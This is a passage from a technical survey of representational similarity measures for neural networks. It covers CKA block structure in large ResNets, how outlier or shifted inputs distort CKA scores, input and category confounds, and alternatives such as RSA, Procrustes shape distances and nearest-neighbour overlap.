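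The layers inside a block still transform their inputs nonlinearly, since their ReLU neurons set about as many activations to zero as neurons elsewhere. But these transformations add little that helps classification. Probe accuracy barely improved inside a block, while it rose steadily through networks without one.

Nguyen and colleagues then deleted residual units one by one from the end of each stage, leaving the residual connections in place so that activations skipped the missing units. Deleting units from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with block structure, unlike in networks without it. The drop in accuracy seemed to depend on the size and clarity of the block. The researchers suggest that block structure could help identify redundant layers and so make networks smaller.

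### Blocks and errors in different networks

Small ResNets trained from different random initializations had similar representations, and a heatmap comparing two of them looked like the heatmap of either one alone. In large networks, layers outside the block were somewhat similar between runs, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. The same was true when wide networks were compared with deep ones of similar accuracy. Without block structure, their layers matched at about the same relative depth, so a layer halfway through the wide network was most similar to a layer halfway through the deep one.

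One component dominates each layer, so the low scores between blocks show that the first components differ but give almost no information about the rest.

Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks learn more similar representations, which seems to contradict this. But their networks had only about ten layers and probably had no block structure.

Wide and deep networks also make different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues compared 62-layer ResNets with 14-layer ResNets twice as wide, which averaged 94.09 and 94.08 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each test image, they measured how many of 100 networks of each design classified it correctly. These rates differed far more between the two designs than between two groups of 100 networks with the same design.

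"Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?" compared two versions of a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, one with a wider third stage and one with a deeper third stage. Average accuracy was 77.97 percent for the wide version and 78.00 percent for the deep one, but accuracy differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, where about 50 would be expected by chance. The wide networks were better on 68 classes of structures and geological formations, at 74.9 percent against 74.6. The deep networks were better on 62 classes of consumer goods, at 72.4 percent against 72.1. The two designs tied on 118 dog breeds. These differences are consistent but tiny, and class explained only 11 percent of the variation in how the two designs did on individual images.

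Block structure is unlikely to explain the different mistakes on CIFAR-10, because the CKA heatmap of the 62-layer ResNet that Kornblith and colleagues examined showed an ordinary checkerboard pattern and no block.

More recent work also finds that similar representations don't guarantee similar predictions. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, studied networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to images that would otherwise cause mistakes. Earlier work using CKA had suggested that such networks all converge on nearly the same representations. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations, according to CKA and three other measures, but agreed less often on the class of an ordinary image. Retraining only the final classification layers brought their predictions closer together, so much of the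 disagreement arose in those layers. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, however, only one of the four similarity measures increased significantly with robustness.

### The images behind a block

In a network with block structure, many layers share the same first component. This suggests that the component captures something real about the images, but another training run produces a different one. To explain this, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) examined individual images in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*.

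They measured how far each test image lay along the first component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant datapoints, as they call them, were the same across the layers of a block and looked alike. In one 164-layer ResNet they all had blue backgrounds, while in another with the same design but a different random start they had white backgrounds. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue, the dominant datapoints shared traits such as a clear pink background or large dark spots. This explains both parts of the puzzle, because the images share a real trait, but that trait can differ between training runs.

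A small group of images can largely determine CKA because variance grows with the square of distance from the mean. Suppose 1 percent of images have an activation of 100 along one direction, and the rest have 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. If all images also vary along 50 other directions with variance 1 each, that direction accounts for 99/149, or 66 percent, of the variance. CKA squares these variances, so two layers that share only that direction have a CKA of 99²/(99² + 50), or 0.995, but it would be zero without that 1 percent of images.

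The experiment on real networks gave the same result. Nguyen and colleagues removed the most dominant 10 percent of test images and recomputed the heatmaps for three 164-layer ResNets, without changing the networks. The block disappeared in all three, and in one of them removing 1 percent was enough.

To test whether background color was responsible, the team made images by copying the top left pixel of a dominant image across the whole frame. These solid-color images produced larger activations than the originals. The network with blue dominant images responded strongly to solid blue and much less to solid white, and the other network did the opposite. Solid green had little effect on either. This is stronger evidence than the resemblance among the dominant images, because solid-color images contain only color.

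Blocks form early in training. In a 110-layer ResNet, the first component explained most of the variance after about 30 training steps, and the heatmap's overall pattern changed little after epoch 20 of 300 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The dominant images, however, kept changing until much later, so heatmaps from two different epochs can look the same even though the layers have come to emphasize a different trait.

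Comparing a layer with itself at different epochs avoids this problem. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, did this over 4,000 epochs of training, which continued long after the networks had fitted their training data perfectly. A bright square on their heatmaps shows a period in which one layer's representation stayed similar, which is different from block structure. They report that these periods often coincide with phases of training, such as the one in which a network memorizes unusual examples. However, they placed the boundary between the first two phases by hand, partly by looking at the CKA heatmaps, so some of the agreement comes from how they chose the boundary.

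Sharon and Dar also found that, in convolutional networks trained with the Adam optimizer, the first layer was more similar to its random starting state late in training than it had been earlier, when the network did best on new images. This happened only if the network was wide enough.

### Training without blocks

If block structure depends on background color, varying the colors during training should weaken it. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly dropped color channels and altered the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the training images, the blocks became much fainter.

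They also attacked the first component directly, by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever it explained more than 20 percent of a layer's variance:

penalty = α × max(λ₁/Σᵢλᵢ − 0.2, 0)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Computing all the principal components at every training step would be expensive, so the method keeps a running estimate of the first one and updates it once per step. The penalty eliminated the block structure, and accuracy didn't suffer:

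| Training data | Network | Standard training, % | With penalty, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 110 layers | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, 10× width | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 218 layers | 74.1 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 layers, 10× width | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 56 layers | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, 10× width | 80.3 | 81.4 |

Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes the outputs of parallel branches in the network, also eliminated the blocks. Pretraining the network on other data weakened them, as did cutting the number of images per training step from 128 to 16, though some blocks remained in the largest networks. The penalty, Shake-Shake and pretraining all made separate training runs more similar to each other.

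The table supports the claim that large networks don't need block structure to be accurate. It doesn't show that block structure reduced their accuracy, because, as Nguyen and colleagues warn, a change in training that removes the block may improve accuracy for some other reason.

### Is the block in the network, the inputs or the measure?

Removing some test images erases the block, so it depends on the data as well as the network. In the 2022 study, networks trained on CIFAR-10 still showed the block when CKA was computed on distorted CIFAR-10 images or on CIFAR-100, but the heatmaps looked very different on tissue images.

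The choice of kernel also affects the result. For a small network, linear, cosine and RBF kernels gave similar heatmaps. For large networks they differed, and the linear kernel produced the most pronounced blocks. Each kernel treats the dominant images differently:

- The linear kernel multiplies activations, so the similarity between two dominant images is enormous and outweighs everything else.
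- The cosine kernel ignores the length of the activation vectors. It shows two groups, dominant and ordinary, with high similarity within each group and low similarity between them.
- The RBF kernel treats all distant points as equally dissimilar. Dominant images point in the same direction but have different lengths, so they end up far from each other as well as from the ordinary images.

Without the dominant images, the blocks disappeared under every kernel, and so did most of the disagreement between kernels.

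Measures based only on close neighbors may show yet another pattern. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares the layers of a 152-layer ResNet with its output on 5,000 ImageNet images. Linear CKA rises steadily from the early layers on. The share of nearest neighbors that a layer has in common with the output behaves qualitatively differently, changing less gradually.

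Still, the network does contribute something real. Solid blue images strongly activate one network and not another, which is a fact about the two networks whatever measure one uses. Changes to training can also remove the effect. So the most plausible reading is that a large network learns an extreme response to a simple trait and carries it through many layers. Linear CKA then magnifies this response until it hides everything else, provided that the test images include the trait. (A few extreme activations cause a related problem in language models.)

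A dominant 1 percent of images can explain the high CKA, but not why probe accuracy stays flat across the redundant layers or why those layers can be deleted without harm, since both results depend on all the images. Perhaps networks with too much capacity for their data tend to develop both extreme responses and redundant layers, without one causing the other. Deleting layers from networks trained with the penalty would test this directly. If the layers were still dispensable, CKA blocks would be at best an indirect sign of redundancy.

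The evidence also comes mainly from large ResNets trained on small datasets. Nguyen and colleagues chose this setting because fields such as medical imaging often have little data. They caution that much larger and more varied datasets need separate study.

### Vision Transformers

By 2021, Transformers had begun to match convolutional networks at classifying images. A vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. It usually adds a class token, which it uses to predict the label. Its attention layers can combine information from any two patches, however far apart, whereas early convolutional layers combine information only within a small neighborhood. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare ViTs with ResNets in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* They trained most of the models on JFT-300M, a Google collection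 of about 300 million images.

The ResNet heatmaps showed separate stages, with little similarity between early and late layers. The ViT heatmaps were much more uniform, and even distant layers were similar. In a direct comparison, the lower half of the ResNet's layers matched about the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half matched roughly the next third. The last third of the ViT was unlike any part of the ResNet, probably because those layers mainly work on the class token.

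The early layers of the ViT and ResNet differ partly because attention can combine distant parts of an image. Some heads in an attention layer mostly combine nearby patches, while others combine patches from across the whole image. Raghu and colleagues compared different sets of heads from the ViT's first attention layer with the lower layers of a ResNet. CKA was highest for the most local heads and fell steadily as the heads' average attention distance grew.

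The uniform heatmap seems to come largely from the skip connections. When the team trained ViTs without skip connections in one unit, the layers before and after that unit were no longer similar. Accuracy fell by about 4 percent when the unit was in the middle of the network. The signal on the skip connections was also much larger relative to what each unit adds in a ViT than in a ResNet. In the toy network at the start of this section, smaller additions would likewise bring the CKA between the sums closer to 1. A small addition can still change the prediction, so a uniform heatmap doesn't imply that the later layers are unimportant.

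These comparisons also depend on the training data. When a ViT was trained on 3 percent of JFT-300M, its lower layers were very similar to those of a ViT trained on the full dataset, but its higher layers were not. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) finds that the similarity between ViT and ResNet representations changes considerably on small datasets, where a ViT needs more layers to reach the representations of a ResNet's early layers.

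Later work has tested whether similar layers in a ViT really do similar things. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, measured the cosine between each token's activations at different layers, instead of CKA, and found groups of consecutive similar layers in many models. They then tried to replace each group with a single layer applied several times in a row, training it to reproduce the original activations at every step. Their main test used DINOv2, a widely used ViT trained without labels:

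| Model | ImageNet accuracy, % | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 |
| 2 reused layers | 81.2 | 39.6 |
| 3 reused layers | 83.0 | 43.0 |
| 4 reused layers | 83.2 | 43.6 |

The segmentation score measures how well a simple classifier can label each part of an image using the model's activations. Two reused layers kept 96 percent of the original accuracy on ImageNet but only 83 percent of the segmentation score, so having separate layers matters more for fine detail than for classification. In another test, swapping layers preserved accuracy within a group but destroyed it between groups. This is much better evidence of shared function than a heatmap. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) reports similar groups in DINOv2 and two other ViTs, and uses them to build smaller models.

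Jacobs and colleagues trained small ViTs with stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers. More skipping made the layers more similar and easier to replace with reused ones. But untrained ViTs were even easier to imitate than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from the architecture.

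## How the choice of inputs can distort a CKA score

A CKA score measures how similarly two networks arrange one set of inputs. Changing the set can change the score a great deal, even if the networks stay the same. In the large ResNets of the previous section, removing at most a tenth of the test images erased a block of high similarity that covered many layers.

### One extreme input

Suppose two layers have one neuron each and receive five inputs. On the first four inputs, one layer's activations are (−1, 1, −1, 1) and the other's are (−1, −1, 1, 1). These are uncorrelated, so linear CKA for those four inputs is 0. The fifth input produces an activation of 10 in both layers. After centering, the activations are (−3, −1, −3, −1, 8) and (−3, −3, −1, −1, 8). Their dot product is 80 and both squared lengths are 84, so linear CKA for all five inputs is (80/84)², or 0.91.

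An extreme input can also hide a similarity. Suppose both layers have activations (−1, 1, −1, 1) on the first four inputs, and the fifth produces 0 in one layer and 10 in the other. The dot product is 4 and the squared lengths are 4 and 84, so CKA is 16/(4 × 84), or about 0.05. The table also includes RBF CKA, with the bandwidth equal to the median distance.

| | Linear CKA, first four inputs | Linear CKA, all five | RBF CKA, all five |
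|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated layers, fifth input extreme in both | 0 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Identical layers, fifth input extreme in one | 1 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

The RBF kernel limits an outlier's effect because no similarity can exceed 1, however far away the outlier lies. It still gives misleading scores here, where the outlier is one of only five inputs, but a single outlier among thousands would have little effect.

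Linear CKA has no such limit, although a larger input set requires a more extreme outlier to lower the score by the same amount. Suppose two one-neuron layers have identical activations on n inputs. If one layer's activation on a single input is then shifted from the mean by c standard deviations, CKA falls to about 1/(1 + c²/n). With 10,000 inputs, a shift of 300 standard deviations lowers CKA to about 0.1.

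Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to give large principal components the most weight, and an input 300 standard deviations from the rest creates such a component. This is the usual defense of CKA, and it correctly describes what the score measures. But a score of 0.05 doesn't show that the layers differ on inputs in general when they agree on all but one of them.

Removing the most extreme inputs and recomputing CKA is an easy check, and in this example it gives the right answer in both cases. A more detailed check, from *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023), scores each input by the cosine between its row in one Gram matrix and its row in the other. The paper compared image networks that differed only in their random initialization and had a CKA above 0.9. On average, 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85, and the networks' predictions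 disagreed most on the low-scoring images. But with a linear kernel, this method can miss an outlier that two layers share. In the first example, all five inputs score 0.95.

### Moving a group of inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when a whole group of inputs moves. They start with a layer's centered activations X, copy them, and shift some of the inputs in the copy by a distance c, all in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

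f(1 − f)d²/V × √PR

Here f is the fraction of inputs that move, and d is the distance between the moved inputs' mean and the other inputs' mean before the shift. V is the total variance of X, and PR is the participation ratio of X. The first factor, f(1 − f)d²/V, is the share of the original variance that separates the two groups. The direction of the shift doesn't appear in the formula.

The derivation is short:

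1. When c is very large, the shift accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy. After centering, a moved input lies at (1 − f)c along the shift and any other input at −fc.
2. Let z be the list of these positions divided by c. The copy's Gram matrix is then close to c²zzᵀ, and its norm is c²‖z‖² = c²nf(1 − f).
3. Its inner product with K = XXᵀ is c²‖Xᵀz‖². Since Xᵀz is nf(1 − f) times the difference between the two group means, this equals c²n²f²(1 − f)²d².
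4. Dividing by both norms gives nf(1 − f)d²/‖K‖, and ‖K‖ = nV/√PR by the definition of the participation ratio.

If only one typical input moves, the limit is about √PR/(n − 1), where PR is the participation ratio and n is the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 100, the limit is about 0.001.

Davari and colleagues tested the result on 20,000 artificial points in 1,000 dimensions, split evenly between two neighboring cubes. They moved one cube away from the other, which left the distances within each cube unchanged. Linear CKA between the old and new positions quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA also fell below 0.2, except when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median distance. The shift had no effect at that bandwidth, but a high score there is weak evidence of similarity anyway.

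They then took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and shifted the representations of all the images in one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted representations dropped toward 0, although the same linear classifier still classified both with over 90 percent accuracy. Such a shift has no effect on a later layer whose weights are at right angles to it.

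### Redrawing a heatmap

Those shifts were made by hand. To see whether a working network could have almost any CKA heatmap, Davari and colleagues trained one further to match a chosen heatmap while keeping its original outputs.

| Target heatmap | Accuracy with linear CKA, % | Accuracy with RBF CKA, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4 | 85.5 |
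| All layers similar | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4 | 84.3 |

Researchers could train networks to produce CKA heatmaps that looked like a Christmas tree or a sword, with accuracy between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. Wide ResNets learned to reproduce a narrow ResNet's heatmap, and their accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points. On corrupted images, the networks trained for the linear targets averaged between 65.5 and 66.0 percent, compared with 66.0 for the original. However, making all the layers of a small vision Transformer dissimilar lowered its accuracy from 88.7 to 85.2 percent.

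In the network whose layers had all become similar, a plot of the last hidden layer's principal components showed that training had achieved this by moving part of a single class far away from everything else. Nobody had designed the training to do that, so the theorem seems to describe the easiest way to change CKA.

Davari and colleagues write that they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or the work that uses it, since these shifts may never occur in many applications. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for a particular heatmap, and manipulation is less of a concern for a researcher who trains all the networks in a study the same way than for one who downloads models of unknown origin. But the dominant images behind block structure arose in ordinary training, so CKA scores can be distorted even when no one has manipulated them.

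The available checks work unevenly against a moved group. Removing outliers is of little use if the group is a tenth of the data. Computing CKA within each group works perfectly when the groups are known, because centering removes a shift that all the inputs have in common. In the cube experiment it would give 1 for each cube. In the retrained network, though, only part of a class had moved, so class labels would not have isolated it. A plot of the first two principal components did reveal it, and costs almost nothing. Varying the kernel is weaker protection, given that the RBF heatmaps were nearly as easy to redraw. (*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) proposes a different kind of kernel alignment in response to such doubts.)

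### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two photos of a blue sky have similar pixels, and the first layers of almost any network will give them similar activations. Two networks can therefore have similar Gram matrices without having learned anything in common. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with 20 CIFAR-10 images in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet. CKA between first layers was 0.99 for the two random networks, but only 0.95 for the trained ResNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

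Their remedy is to subtract the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can predict. Let K⁰ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs. The corrected matrix for a layer with Gram matrix K is

dK = K − αK⁰, where α = ⟨K, K⁰⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩

This is ordinary linear regression, with one data point for every pair of inputs. The result may not be a valid kernel, so they remove its negative eigenvalues and rescale it before computing CKA.

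The effect can be large. Suppose two layers each have a CKA of 0.9 with the raw inputs and 0.9 with each other. Without the eigenvalue step, the corrected score is (0.9 − 0.9²)/(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.47. If their CKA with each other were 0.81, the corrected score would be 0, since their similarity to the inputs would explain all of their similarity to each other.

In the demonstration with 20 images, the correction lowered the score for the random networks from 0.99 to 0.43 and the score for the trained pair from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored higher, as expected. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of these pairs were clearly more similar than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA identified none of the pairs and the corrected version identified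 all of them. From the fifth block on, neither worked. The size of the improvement also depends on how the random networks are made. In an earlier version of the paper, shuffling a trained network's weights gave average detection rates of 41 percent for ordinary CKA and 51 percent for the corrected version, compared with 24 and 50 percent when noise was added instead.

The correction made the most difference for text in different languages. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and compared each result with the original model. They scored each fine-tuned model on text in its own language, so differences between the texts mixed with differences between the models. English makes up the largest part of the original training data, so they expected the Russian version to have changed more than the English one. Ordinary CKA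 tended to give the opposite order, with an average rank correlation of −0.23 between CKA and the similarity of each language to English. After the correction, the correlation was 0.72, although four languages make a very small ranking. For four styles of image, the correlation rose only from 0.68 to 0.75.

Two layers that both preserve how the images are arranged in pixel space also arrange the images alike, so CKA correctly scores them as similar. That score should not be taken as evidence that the layers learned the same thing. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network, one trained on random labels and one that was never trained, although their features were not equally useful to simple classifiers.

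Random re-pairing, the earlier remedy for chance similarity, doesn't help here because it destroys the correspondence between the shared inputs. A comparison with untrained networks is a better baseline. Cui and colleagues expect their correction to change little when all comparisons use one dataset, and note that it helps mainly in early layers. The correction seems most useful when a study compares scores from different datasets, as in the language experiment.

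### Agreement on categories

Even with pixel similarity subtracted, a set of images with many categories as distinct as dogs and cars may give high CKA just because almost every competent image classifier separates them. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that this agreement masks any disagreement about individual images.

The argument splits the activation matrix into X = M + W. Each row of M is the mean activation of that image's class, and W contains the differences from those means. The centered Gram matrix is then

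H(MMᵀ + MWᵀ + WMᵀ + WWᵀ)H

If the classes are far apart, the MMᵀ term dominates. If all the images belong to one class, every row of M is the same, so centering removes M and only WWᵀ remains.

CKA can be high even when two networks agree only on the class means. Suppose the means of ten classes vary along nine directions with variance 10 each, and the images within classes vary along 90 other directions with variance 1 each. Half of the total variance is then between classes and half within them. If the two networks agree completely on the class means and on nothing else, their CKA on a large sample is 900/(900 + 90), or 0.91.

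The evidence comes from a competition run by Re-Align (2026), a workshop on comparing representations. The organizers asked entrants either to pick 1,000 images on which a fixed collection of 141 vision models would disagree most, or to pick the 20 models that agreed most on a hidden set of images. Both tasks were scored with CKA, and "Dogs aren't Cars" won both.

Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes an entry for the first task that drew all its images from 6,250 photos of 118 dog breeds and seven wild relatives. The average CKA on the full collection was about 0.45. The entrants then searched for the 1,000 photos that gave the lowest average CKA across 25 of the models.

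That figure doesn't isolate the effect of categories, because the search would have lowered CKA on any pool of images. A fair control would be 1,000 random dog photos, or the same search over mixed categories. The second-placed entry also reached about 0.45. Dog breeds are themselves ImageNet classes, so using only dogs doesn't remove "the categorical signal entirely", contrary to the abstract.

Another entry provides more direct evidence, since it scored the same sets of 20 models on different images. Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* reports these averages:

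| Set of models | Ten easy classes | CIFAR-100 | Competition images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, chosen for high CKA on the ten classes | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Vision Transformers, chosen by hand | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Models with attention, chosen by search | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Mainly convolutional, chosen for high CKA on CIFAR-100 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Every set scored highest on the ten easy classes. The drop from 0.96 to 0.68 exaggerates the effect, because a set chosen for its score on one group of images will usually do worse on another. The hand-picked Transformers avoid this problem, and their score fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. The first two columns also use just 500 images each.

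For the second task, the winning entry in *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* consisted mostly of small convolutional networks, with an average CKA of 0.76. The entrants had expected vision Transformers to win, but on one set of test images a Transformer-only selection averaged 0.39, while the winning set averaged 0.65. They infer that small networks lack the capacity to develop their own representations and so rely on the categories. This is a guess, because they didn't vary capacity within a fixed architecture, and the winning set also includes VGG-11, an old design with more than 100 million parameters.

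Categories are arguably the most important thing a classifier represents, so it is reasonable for them to dominate CKA when the question is whether two networks group images into the same categories. But a high score does not show that the networks represent individual images alike, as the example with a CKA of 0.91 demonstrates. Researchers can test whether they do by subtracting each class's mean from both activation matrices before computing CKA, which requires labels but no special images.

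### How well rankings carry over to other images

Although CKA scores depend heavily on the images, a pair of models that is relatively similar on one dataset tends to be relatively similar on another, with many exceptions. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) computed linear CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on 23 datasets, from everyday photos to satellite and medical images. The correlation between the scores from two datasets averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Correlations were lowest for datasets of aircraft and medical images.

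The models' training objective mattered more for the consistency of scores than their architecture or size. Scores were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and least consistent between models trained on labels and models trained to match images with captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so the features transfer poorly to images outside those categories. Another explanation they offer is that the layer they used may be further from the training task in self-supervised models. The effect of the training objective is also hard to separate from that of the training data, because only models trained with captions had used the largest datasets.

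A result from Ciernik and colleagues counts against the stronger claim in "Dogs aren't Cars", that CKA on many categories mostly measures shared competence. If that were true, accurate models should all have high CKA with one another on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of accurate models with low CKA on ImageNet, and only a weak link between CKA and the difference in the two models' accuracy. The link was strong on datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers or pets. Categories can inflate CKA, but evidently not enough to make all accurate models look alike.

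The study also found that linear CKA on ImageNet stabilized with about 10,000 images, or ten per class, while RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth needed 30,000. Samples of this size make a score stable for ImageNet, but no number of ImageNet images would make it valid for satellite photos.

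## Other measures and how they compare in tests

CKA is one of more than thirty measures in the 2023 survey by Klabunde and colleagues. Apart from the CCA family, the main alternatives compare the order of distances between inputs, rotate one layer onto another, count shared neighbors, or run part of one network on another's activations.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method neuroscientists developed for comparing brains with models, works as follows:

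1. Choose a measure of dissimilarity, such as Euclidean distance, and compute it for every pair of inputs in each representation. This gives two n-by-n tables, D_X and D_Y.
2. List the entries above the diagonal of each table. There are n(n − 1)/2 of them, one per pair.
3. Correlate the two lists, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values.

With Euclidean distances, RSA is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling, as CKA is. The rank correlation also makes the score invariant to any change that keeps the distances in the same order. If the dissimilarity is instead 1 minus the correlation between two inputs' activations, RSA is not invariant to every rotation, because the correlation subtracts each input's mean over the neurons, and a rotation can change that mean.

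Williams proved that RSA is equivalent to linear CKA when it uses squared Euclidean distances, centers the two distance tables as in CKA, and compares them by their cosine. Centering turns each table of distances into −2 times the centered Gram matrix, and the factor of −2 cancels in the cosine. The proof also covers the RBF kernel, which corresponds to distances that level off once two inputs are far apart.

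Most RSA studies skip the centering, which can change the result considerably. Suppose three inputs have activations (−1, 0, 1) in one single-neuron layer and (1, −2, 1) in another. The two neurons are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances between inputs are 1, 1 and 4 in the first layer and 9, 9 and 0 in the second. Without centering, their cosine similarity is 18/54, or 1/3, and Williams notes that no three points in a plane can score lower. Spearman's correlation between the same distances is −1.

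The proof doesn't extend to rank correlations, which RSA usually uses, so RSA can still detect things that CKA misses. One extreme input affects only n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 distances between inputs, or 0.02 percent of them with 10,000 inputs. If two layers agree on everything else, rank-based RSA stays high, while linear CKA can fall close to 0.

### Procrustes and shape distances

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains between two representations after one has been rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. For centered activation matrices X and Y,

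d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

The best Q comes from the singular value decomposition of YᵀX. If YᵀX = USVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ, and

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖₊

where ‖YᵀX‖₊ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values in S. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) contrasts this distance, which depends on the scale of the activations, with an angular version that doesn't:

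θ = arccos(‖YᵀX‖₊ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖))

Rescaling both matrices to length 1 first also removes the dependence on scale. If one layer has fewer neurons, *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) describes adding columns of zeros to its matrix until the sizes match. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) instead reduces both layers to the same number of principal components, which discards some of the variance.

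The angular distance has the same invariances as linear CKA but weights the components differently. CKA's numerator sums the squared singular values of YᵀX, while Procrustes sums the singular values themselves, so small components count for more. Suppose two layers share one component with variance 100, and each also has 100 components with variance 1 that are unrelated to the other layer's. On a large sample, CKA is 100²/(100² + 100), or 0.99, although half of each layer's variance is unrelated to the other layer. The cosine in the Procrustes formula is 100/200, or 0.5.

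Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between two layers is small, linear readouts from them are similar on average. Similar readouts don't always imply a small distance. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the Procrustes error must be small if linear CKA is close enough to 1, but 0.99 isn't close enough in this example.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) placed Procrustes in a larger family of shape metrics. These are true distances, meaning they are zero only for equivalent representations, are the same in both directions, and satisfy the triangle inequality, so going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. The proof requires that the allowed alignments preserve lengths, and that undoing or combining them always gives another allowed alignment. Allowing only reorderings of neurons gives a strict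 one-to-one matching. Whitening both layers before rotating gives a distance based on CCA.

The triangle inequality matters when researchers group many networks by similarity. Suppose three single-neuron layers have centered activation vectors at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. If distance is measured as 1 − CKA, the middle layer is 0.25 from each of the others, but the outer two are 0.75 apart, which is more than 0.25 + 0.25. A clustering algorithm could therefore group two distant layers together because both are close to a third. Williams and colleagues note that many algorithms for clustering and nearest-neighbor search rely on the inequality for their guarantees. They applied their metrics to a database of 432,000 image networks and to recordings from mouse visual cortex, where they used the representations to predict each region's place in the anatomical hierarchy.

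Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but this isn't a decisive reason to abandon CKA, because CKA is a cosine and its angle, arccos(CKA), satisfies the inequality too. Procrustes also needs large samples. When Williams and colleagues treated every position in a convolutional layer as a separate neuron, the distance between layers was still rising at 10,000 images, so a smaller sample would make the layers look too similar. Their metric for convolutional layers stabilizes with fewer images. It also distinguishes a coherent image from one with its pixels scrambled in a fixed way, which CKA and ordinary Procrustes do not.

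### Nearest neighbors and CKNNA

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap ignores most distances altogether. For each input, one finds its k nearest neighbors in each representation and computes the share they have in common. The score is the average over all inputs:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖ(xᵢ) ∩ Nₖ(yᵢ)| / k

Here Nₖ(xᵢ) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in X. The score is 1 if every input has the same k neighbors in both representations, and k/(n − 1) on average if the representations are unrelated. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) used k = 10 and 1,000 images to compare vision models, so unrelated representations would score about 0.01 on average. The score stays the same under rotation, uniform scaling, and any other change that keeps each input's neighbors.

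Suppose four inputs form the corners of a rectangle that is 11 units wide and 10 high in one layer, and 110 wide and 20 high in another. The short side has doubled and the long side is ten times as long, but the order of the distances is still short side, long side, diagonal. Each input therefore has the same nearest neighbors in both layers, and the overlap is 1 for any k. Rank-based RSA is also 1. Linear CKA is 0.79, because nearly all the variance in the second layer lies along the long side.

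The opposite case, high CKA with low neighbor overlap, is probably more common with real images. In the earlier example of ten classes, two networks agreed only on the class means, and CKA was 0.91. With 100 images per class, each image's ten nearest neighbors come almost entirely from its own class, but the neighbors in one network are independent of those in the other, so the expected overlap is about 10/99, or 0.10. Neighbor overlap thus detects disagreement within classes without labels.

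Centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA) is a hybrid of the two measures, also from Huh and colleagues. It multiplies matching entries of the centered Gram matrices, as CKA does, but only for pairs that are close in both representations:

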